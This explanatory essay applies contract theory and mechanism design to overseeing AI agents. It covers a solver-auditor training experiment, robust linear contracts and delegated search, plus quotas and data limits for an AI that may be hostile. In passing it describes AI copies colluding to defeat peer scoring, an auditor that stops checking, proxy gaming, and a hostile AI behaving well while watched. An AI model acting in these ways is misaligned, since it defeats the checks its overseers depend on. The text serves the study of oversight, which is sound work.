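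Suppose the advisers are in a Nash equilibrium. If any one of them switched to answering as a perfectly aligned adviser would, the company would learn its best choice, and it would act the same way whichever adviser had switched. In equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching alone, so their average payoff wouldn't rise. The average payoff moves exactly with the company's benefit, so the company wouldn't gain either. It must therefore already be doing as well as it would with an aligned adviser.

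When the condition holds only approximately, the company can fall short by at most 2ε. Suppose the company may also keep its old database, which no adviser represents. The average adviser now favours buying by $100,000. The constant c can split that difference, so ε is $50,000 and the guarantee allows a loss of up to $100,000. If the advisers cared only about their commissions, their average would contain no information about the company's benefit, and the guarantee would be useless.

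The proof assumes that an aligned adviser can tell the company its best choice. Collina and colleagues remove this assumption for a company that evaluates all the advisers and then consults only the best one. Such a company comes within 2ε of what it would get from an aligned adviser.

They also tested whether the condition is plausible. In one experiment, a language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios under 100 rewordings of the same instructions. A weighted average of these judgements matched those made under the original instructions much better than the judgements from any single rewording did. This was a favourable case, because the rewordings all had the same target. Similar results with survey answers from real people are more encouraging, but an average can't remove a bias that every available model shares.

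### An experiment with a solver and an auditor

These theorems assume the designer can work out how agents will respond to rewards. A developer can also search for good rewards by trial and error. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with two language models, a *solver* that answers questions and an *auditor* that checks the answers.

They begin with a simple game that shows why the auditor needs incentives too. Suppose the solver gains 0.5 from a misleading answer and loses 2 if an audit exposes it. The solver is then indifferent between honesty and deception when the auditor checks 25% of answers. If the penalty doubles to 4, that rate falls to 12.5%. The auditor gains 1 for catching a bad answer, loses 0.1 on each audit and loses 0.5 for a false alarm, so it is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when 60% of answers are honest.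 In equilibrium, doubling the penalty therefore halves the auditing but leaves honesty at 60%.

For the experiment, both models started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor wrote one test intended to expose an error, or also declined. The researchers gave each result a value:

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no false alarm | 1.0 |
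| Wrong program, caught by the auditor | 0.5 |
| Solver declines | 0.1 |
| Correct program, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, not caught | −1.0 |

In each of 80 rounds, a controller then picked one of eight sets of training rewards, trained both models with it and measured the average value of the results. It chose the sets by Thompson sampling, which favours options with good results but keeps trying uncertain ones. The next table gives the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program, on 200 programming tasks held out from training.

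| Training method | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Controller changes the rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

Partway through training with the default rewards, the auditor declined to test 99.7% of programs, so most errors went unnoticed. The simple game predicts this failure.

On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming tasks, the solver trained with changing rewards submitted wrong programs 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for the solver trained with fixed 0-or-1 rewards. But it declined so often that it also solved fewer tasks, and its results had a lower value than the untrained model's. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed on 99% of the tasks it had declined and on 85% of all tasks. It was declining the harder tasks, but most of the tasks it attempted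 were also too hard for it.

The experiment is good evidence that rewards for an auditor can fail as the solver improves, but weaker evidence for the search method. The controller used each of the eight reward sets between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their values were almost equal. Changing the rewards at random might have worked just as well, but the experiment didn't test that. Each method also had only one training run, with small models and programs that a computer could test.

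### When the assumptions fail

Most of the first-best results assume that rewards are free and unlimited. To correct a bias of 300 servers, the company needs a charge of 0.6 per unit. If it can impose only 0.4, a bias of 100 servers remains and the company loses $10,000. Peer scoring can require much larger rewards. If one type gains up to $5,000 more than another from the same action, then with the beliefs in the code-review example, the designer has to multiply the scores by up to $22,500. If the two types' beliefs differed by only one percentage point, the multiplier could reach $25 million.

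*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework to repeated work in which the designer may not observe the agent's actions. In one version, the loss caused by the agent's initial private information shrinks as that information becomes outdated, but the loss caused by limited incentives can persist.

The designer also has to know what form the bias takes. If the company penalises disagreement because it expects opposite biases, but both agents want 200 servers too many, they will agree and the penalty won't correct the bias. The test of ability can fail for a similar reason. If the company sets caps of 600 and 900 because it believes stronger agents are less biased, when they are actually more biased, its average loss is about $64,200, compared with $46,800 under the common cap.

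Committing to a scheme is hardest when it relies on an outcome that nobody wants. The monitor's menu deters lies only if the company would let the agent add 1,800 servers. If the monitor expects a manager to step in, it will report a bias of 200, and the company will lose about $9,300 instead of nothing. When advisers compete, their vendors have to commit as well. A vendor that replaces its model after winning the contract is no longer bound by the old model's behaviour.

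Collusion can defeat peer scoring. In the code-review example, honest agents earn an average score of 2/3. If both agree to always report "clean", each earns 7/9 and the company ships every faulty change. Either could earn more by breaking the agreement, but copies of one model might keep to it. A bad equilibrium can also arise without any agreement, if one agent always reports "flaw" and the other "clean", so that nothing ships. Bergemann and colleagues prove only that the desired behaviour is one equilibrium, and leave preventing collusion to later work. The penalty for disagreement is less vulnerable to collusion. If the two agents with opposite biases acted as one, they would count the penalty twice, and their errors would fall from 20 servers to about 11.

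Finally, the agent has to value the reward. A trained model need only behave reliably as though it were choosing the higher reward. If an agent with a bias of 300 servers gives the company's charge half the intended weight, half the bias remains and the loss is $22,500. If it ignores the charge, the loss is $90,000. An enforced cap of 700 servers would still reduce that loss to $54,000, because a cap works whether or not the agent values the reward.

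## What a guarantee costs in performance

A cap on servers protects the payments company from a biased agent, but it also stops an unbiased one from adding servers the company needs. Quantilizers give up performance in a similar way, and schemes that reach the first best avoid this loss only while their assumptions hold. Two economic models show how large the loss can be. In the first, the agent cares about money but may have options the designer has never thought of. In the second, the agent may be hostile, and no payment will change its behaviour.

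### Paying a share of the output

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a designer who knows only some of the actions an agent can take. Each action has a cost to the agent and leads to an uncertain output. The designer sees only the output, so the payment can depend only on that. The payment can never be negative. Both sides care about how much money they make on average. The designer judges a contract by its worst average result across all possible sets of actions that include the known ones.

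Suppose the payments company hires a vendor whose AI system will look for ways to cut the company's computing bill. The company knows of one method, which saves E = $100,000 on average and costs the vendor c = $25,000 to carry out. The vendor may have other methods that the company can't list or assign probabilities to.

If the known method were the only one, the company could pay the vendor a quarter of the savings, which just covers the vendor's costs, and keep $75,000. But the vendor would make no profit, so if it also had a free method that saved a few dollars, it would prefer that one, and the company would gain almost nothing.

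A larger share α gives the company a guarantee:

1. The known method would earn the vendor an average profit of αE − c, so the vendor will choose another method only if it earns at least as much.
2. Costs are never negative, so the vendor's average payment is at least as large as its profit. The company therefore pays at least αE − c on average, whatever the vendor does.
3. For every α dollars the vendor receives, the company keeps 1 − α. The company's average result is therefore at least ((1 − α)/α)(αE − c), which equals (1 − α)(E − c/α).

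| Vendor's share α | Company's result if the known method is the only one | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $75,000 | $0 |
| 40% | $60,000 | $22,500 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 60% | $40,000 | $23,300 |
| 75% | $25,000 | $16,700 |

The best share is √(c/E), and it guarantees (√E − √c)². Here the share is one half and the guarantee is $25,000. In the worst case, the vendor has a free method that saves just over $50,000. Paying half instead of a quarter lowers the company's result by $25,000 if there are no surprises and raises its worst case by $25,000.

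The guarantee is a third of the $75,000 that the company could earn if it knew there were no other methods. In general, the fraction is (√E − √c)/(√E + √c). It would be 82% if the known method cost the vendor $1,000, but only 5% if it cost $81,000. A designer who already knows a very profitable option therefore gives up only a small share of the profit in exchange for a guarantee.

### Why linear pay is best

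Carroll proved that no contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one, which pays a fixed share of output, unless the designer chooses the contract at random.

Other contracts, such as a bonus scheme, can reward the vendor for choosing a method that is worse for the company. Suppose the company pays $50,000 if savings reach $80,000 and nothing otherwise, and the known method always saves exactly $100,000. That method still earns the vendor $25,000 after costs. But the vendor might also have a free method that saves $80,000 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. On average, it would earn the vendor just over $25,000 and leave the company with about $15,000.

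The company can improve on the bonus by paying the vendor 62.5% of the savings. This also pays $50,000 for savings of $80,000, and never pays less than the bonus at any other level. Yet the company's guarantee rises from $15,000 to $22,500, because the vendor now earns more from the known method and will abandon it only for one that earns it even more.

Carroll's proof makes the same replacement for any contract. On a graph of payment against output, the average results the vendor could produce by mixing outputs fill an area around the pay curve, and the company's worst case lies on the edge of that area. A straight line touching the edge at that point never pays less than the original contract, so the vendor's assured profit can't fall. Along the line, a higher payment to the vendor also means a better result for the company, so the company's guarantee can't fall either. If the line includes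 a lump sum, the company can drop it without affecting the vendor's choice.

Carroll shows that the guarantee is the same whether the vendor has many unknown methods or at most one, provided that method could be anything. Offering the vendor a menu of contracts doesn't improve the guarantee. Some linear contract is still optimal if the company knows a minimum cost for each level of savings, which rules out large savings for free.

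According to *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, linear pay also has the best guarantee when the designer knows the cost and average reward of every action but not how the rewards vary around their averages. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) proves that when the designer knows everything and there are n possible actions, the best contract can earn the designer up to n times as much as the best linear one. Such large gaps arise only when there are many actions, with enormous differences in both their costs and their average rewards.

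### When the guarantee fails

Carroll's proof holds only if the contract pays for the quantity the designer values. If it pays a share of a proxy instead, the vendor and the company have a common interest only in the proxy. For example, the vendor could cut the computing bill by $60,000 by moving charges to another department's account. The company would pay the vendor $30,000 and save nothing. Its loss has no fixed limit, because it grows with the size of the false saving.

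The guarantee also depends on how bad the output can be. Carroll sets the lowest possible output at zero. If the vendor's work could instead cause a loss of up to M, the best contract pays a share of the amount by which output exceeds −M, and its guarantee is

E + c − 2√(c(E + M)).

With the same E and c, the guarantee reaches zero when M is $56,250. If the work could expose customer records at a cost of $5 million, the best contract guarantees only that the company will lose no more than about $589,000 on average. A company that cares only about the worst case would do better not to hire the vendor. If the possible harm is unlimited, the worst-case loss is too.

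Large private gains from bad actions have a similar effect. Suppose the vendor could make up to $39,000 on the side by doing something useless to the company. The guarantee is then calculated as if the known method cost $64,000, and it falls from $25,000 to $4,000. If the vendor could make $75,000 on the side, the guarantee would disappear. Carroll therefore considers the model unsuitable for agents that might be able to steal the whole output.

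Much of what the company loses by being cautious comes from the rule that payments to the vendor can't be negative. If the vendor had enough money, the company could sell it the right to all the savings for $75,000 and be certain of that sum, whatever methods the vendor had. The vendor would then bear all the risk, including the risk of harm, so it would need enough money to cover those losses as well as the price.

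### Drawing the share at random

The company can raise its guarantee above $25,000 by choosing the vendor's share at random. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the company should still offer only linear contracts, and that the gain over any fixed share can be arbitrarily large. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (Peng and Tang, 2024) gives a formula for the best distribution. In the example, the company draws a share between zero and about 62%, with a median of 38%, and its guarantee rises to $38,200.

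Randomising the share raises the company's worst-case result and lowers its result in the favourable case until the two are equal. About 30% of the time, the share is below a quarter and the known method isn't worthwhile for the vendor. If the known method is the only one, the company earns $38,200 on average, compared with $50,000 when it always pays half.

Drawing the share at random works only if the vendor's options are fixed before the draw. A free method that saves $50,000 is the worst case for a share of one half, but a different method would be the worst case for a share of one third, so no single set of options is the worst case for every share. The advantage would disappear if the options could depend on the share drawn, as might happen with an AI system that searches for new methods after it sees its contract.

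### Accepting only good enough proposals

Sometimes a designer can't pay for results but can refuse bad proposals. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) studies an agent that examines n possible solutions and proposes one. The designer sees only that proposal and accepts or rejects it. The agent proposes whichever acceptable solution it likes best.

They prove that the designer can always secure at least half the average value of the best of the n solutions, by accepting only proposals above a threshold. To see why, set the threshold θ at the median value of the best solution:

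1. At least one solution passes half the time, so the designer gets at least θ half the time.
2. Whenever exactly one solution passes, the agent has to propose it, and the designer also gets the excess above θ. For any given solution, the chance that none of the others passes is at least one half. The designer therefore receives on average at least half of all the excesses added together.
3. The best solution is never worth more than θ plus all the excesses, so the designer gets at least half its average value.

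Suppose an AI system examines ten designs for the payments company, with values spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. The system gains most from the designs that are worst for the company.

| Rule | Company's average result |
|---|---|
| Accept any proposal | $9,100 |
| Accept above $93,300 (the median of the best design) | $48,200 |
| Accept above $76,800 (the best threshold here) | $78,300 |
| Company picks the best design itself | $90,900 |

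One half is therefore a floor for all cases, and a company that knows how the values are distributed can often do much better. The guaranteed fraction rises to 63% if the agent's preferences are unrelated to the designer's. It approaches 74.5% for large n if the designer can also see how much the agent gains from its proposal.

The threshold depends on n but not on the agent's interests. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how hard the agent searched matters more than knowing what it stands to gain. The designer must also be able to recognise the value of a proposal when it sees one, and no proposal can be worth less than zero. A company that can't tell whether a software change will leak customer records meets neither condition.

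### An AI that may be hostile

Carroll assumes the vendor responds to money, even though it may be unhelpful. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) drops that assumption. In the paper, a designer asks an AI system to decide which patients should receive a risky treatment. The AI either shares the designer's aims or wants to do as much damage as possible, and the designer doesn't know which. A successful treatment is worth 1, a failed one −1, and no treatment 0.

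Take 100 patients from a group in which the treatment succeeds 60% of the time. The designer can ignore the AI and treat everyone, which guarantees 60 successes and 40 failures, a net gain of 0.2 per patient.

The designer can instead fix a quota of 60 patients and let the AI choose them. An aligned AI with good enough data picks exactly the 60 who will benefit, for a result of 0.6. A hostile AI picks all 40 who will not benefit and 20 who will, for a result of −0.2. Compared with ignoring the AI, the designer gains 0.4 in the best case and loses 0.4 in the worst.

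| Patients treated | Aligned AI | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 80 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 60 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Each unit gained in the best case means losing one unit in the worst case, and Fudenberg and Liang prove that this rate is the same for every group. The designer can choose how much to trade but can't improve the rate by changing the quota. Treating fewer than 60 patients is never worthwhile, because some higher quota does better in both cases.

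The guaranteed result is a third of the ideal one, as in Carroll's example. But the company's $25,000 in that example comes from the vendor's work, while the 0.2 here comes from a decision the designer could make without any AI. If an agent may be hostile and nothing else restrains it, a designer who cares only about the worst case gives up everything the agent could contribute.

### Quotas and restricted inputs

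The quota is already a safeguard. Without it, a hostile AI could treat only the 40 patients who will not benefit, and the worst case would be −0.4 instead of −0.2. Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025), an earlier version of the model, had no quotas, and groups with success rates between one third and two thirds faced a worse trade-off than other groups. Quotas are also practical, because a hospital can count how many patients it treated even if it can't judge each decision.

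The second safeguard limits the information the AI receives. Suppose the designer chooses patient data that can never show more than an 80% chance of success, though it may show that a patient has no chance at all. At best, the data divides the 100 patients into 25 who will certainly not benefit and 75 with an 80% chance. An aligned AI treats the 75, of whom 60 benefit, and the result is 0.45. A hostile AI withholds treatment from 25 of the patients with an 80% chance and treats the 25 who cannot benefit instead. It therefore treats 40 who benefit and 35 who don't, so the worst case is 0.05.

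| Highest chance of success the data can show | Patients treated | Aligned AI | Hostile AI | Gain per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (no information) | 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | – |
| 70% | 86 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 75 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| 100% (no restriction) | 60 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 1.0 |

With the 80% limit, the overall result for patients is positive even if the AI is hostile. The last column compares each row with ignoring the AI. Tighter limits carry less risk per unit of benefit.

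The designer should restrict only the evidence that patients will benefit, not the evidence that they will be harmed. The sensible default in this group is to treat everyone, so the AI is useful only for finding patients to leave out. An aligned AI can do that better with data on who will be harmed, whereas data on who is certain to benefit mainly helps a hostile AI deny those patients treatment. If the designer restricted the evidence of harm instead, so that no patient's chance of benefiting appeared to be below 27%, the best case would still be 0.45, but the worst case would fall to −0.20.

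In a group where treatment usually fails, the default is to treat nobody and the rule reverses. Fudenberg and Liang give the example of a success rate of 4/9. For a designer who puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, the best data can make it certain that a patient will benefit but can never put a patient's chance of benefiting below one third. The designer then treats one patient in six, and the result is 0.17 if the AI is aligned and −0.06 if it is hostile.

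These limits may be hard to enforce in practice. They concern what the data could reveal to the most capable reader, and an AI system may find a pattern in medical images that no doctor knew about. Fudenberg and Liang let the designer choose any limits and leave the task of deriving them from real data to later work. The designer must also know each group's success rate, which is reasonable to assume for an established treatment but not for a new one.

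### Which groups to hand over first

A designer with several groups should rely on the AI first for the group whose success rate is closest to 50%. Fudenberg and Liang illustrate this with three age groups. The third column below gives the highest ratio of best-case gain to worst-case loss. A designer approaches this ratio by giving the AI very little information. The last column gives the weight on the worst case at which the designer should stop using the AI.

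| Age | Success rate | Most gained per unit of loss | Weight at which to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 1.25 | 0.56 |

The differences come from how much a wrong decision loses under the tightest limits. In the 70% group, the data will always show that an average patient has a 70% chance of benefiting. Wrongly leaving out such a patient loses 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, while correctly leaving out a patient who would be harmed saves 1. In the oldest group, wrongly treating a patient with a 10% chance loses 0.8, and correctly treating one who will benefit gains 1. Near 50%, the loss from a mistake about an average patient is almost zero.

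With unrestricted data and a weight of 0.5, the designer should stop using the AI in every group. Restricting the data therefore makes some reliance on the AI worthwhile even for quite cautious designers.

The 50% figure comes from treating a failure as being as bad as a success is good. If a failure were ten times as bad, treatment would be worthwhile only above a 91% chance of success, and the order of the groups would change.

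### Which criterion to use

The results so far depend on how the designer weighs the worst case against everything else, and economists disagree about this.

The argument for considering only the worst case is strongest when the designer can't list what might happen, because a company can't sensibly assign a probability to a method it has never thought of. Carroll adds that real decision-makers work with rough models, so they may reasonably prefer a rule that performs acceptably across many of them. A worst-case guarantee also still holds if a more capable agent arrives, while an estimate based on the old agent's behaviour may not.

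However, the worst-case criterion ignores how likely the worst case is. In the 60% group, a designer who follows it treats everyone and earns 0.2, even if the chance that the AI is hostile is one in a million. The criterion can also make learning about the agent worthless. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) extends Carroll's problem to repeated dealings in which the designer can observe the agent's actions and learn from them. Under a worst-case criterion, the designer can still do best by offering Carroll's original contract in every period.

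Fudenberg and Liang use a compromise that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. The designer maximises

η × (worst case) + (1 − η) × (best case),

where η is a number between 0 and 1. In the 60% group, a designer should leave the data unrestricted if η is at most 0.3, choose the 80% limit if η is about 0.47, and ignore the AI if η is above 0.83. This uses more information than the worst case alone and doesn't require a probability for every possible behaviour. But nothing in the theory tells the designer what η should be. The formula also ignores everything between the extremes, so it can't distinguish an AI that is usually excellent from one that is usually mediocre if their best and worst cases are the same.

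In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) base the weight on the known probability that an adviser is honest. An adviser who is not honest may say anything. The designer takes the average result with an honest adviser and the worst result with the other kind, and weights each by the probability of that kind of adviser.

The provably best response is to take moderate advice at face value and treat extreme advice as less extreme. In one example, a doctor and an AI system have independent evidence about whether a patient is ill, and the doctor orders more tests if illness is more likely than not. The table shows the range of AI reports that the doctor should accept as stated. The doctor should treat a report outside that range as if it were at the nearest end of the range.

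| Chance that the AI is honest | Reports to take at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Suppose the AI is 90% likely to be honest and reports a 99% chance of illness, while the doctor's own evidence suggests 20%. Taking the report at face value, the doctor would combine the two into a 96% chance. If the doctor instead treats the report as 76%, the combined chance is 44%, and the doctor doesn't order the tests. The doctor discounts the report because an honest AI is seldom that certain, whereas a dishonest one would often claim to be if that worked. This caution means the doctor sometimes disregards an honest AI when it is most sure.

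With two possible states, such as ill or healthy, advice is worthless unless the adviser is more likely than not to be honest, because a dishonest adviser can reverse its reports and cancel out the information. With more states, cancelling out the information is harder. Suppose an outage has ten equally likely causes, and an adviser that knows the cause is honest only 20% of the time. If it otherwise names a wrong cause at random, the cause it names has a 20% chance of being right, compared with about 9% for each of the others. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N states, the required chance of honesty can be as low as 1/N.

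When the designer has only two possible actions and no evidence of its own, its best policy is to follow the adviser completely or ignore it. In the 60% group, an AI that decides each patient's treatment without a quota produces 0.6 if aligned and −0.4 if hostile. Ignoring the AI guarantees 0.2, so following it is better only if the chance of alignment is above 60%. Fudenberg and Liang's quota lowers that threshold to 50%, and adding their 80% limit lowers it to 37.5%. Both lower thresholds assume that the data is as informative as the designer allows. If the data were useless, even an aligned AI would have to fill the 60% quota at random and would earn only 0.12, less than the designer gets by ignoring it.

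The third option is to assign probabilities to everything and choose the highest expected value. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann et al., 2026) argues that an AI may be worth using for a particular task even if it is significantly misaligned, because it may be more accurate than the designer or have better options. Trusting an AI with any problem at all would require almost perfect alignment and complete confidence in its beliefs. This approach avoids the waste of refusing help because of a remote danger. If the AI in the treatment example is 95% likely to be aligned, relying on it is worth 0.56 on average, almost three times the certain 0.2.

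The main weakness of expected value is that it takes the 95% probability of honesty as known. A designer usually estimates this probability from the AI's past behaviour, but a hostile AI that plans ahead has a strong reason to behave well while the designer is watching. Dworczak and Smolin's approach has the same weakness.

Treating more patients doesn't remove the risk, because a hostile AI is hostile towards all of them, whereas chance errors tend to cancel out. With 10,000 patients, full reliance produces a total of 6,000, or −2,000 if the AI is hostile. The average is 5,600 if the 95% estimate is right. With the 80% limit, the total is 4,500, or 500 if the AI is hostile, and the average is 4,300. The designer gives up 1,300 on average, about 23%, but even a hostile AI can't make the total negative. Many designers would accept that trade, especially if they doubted the 95% estimate.
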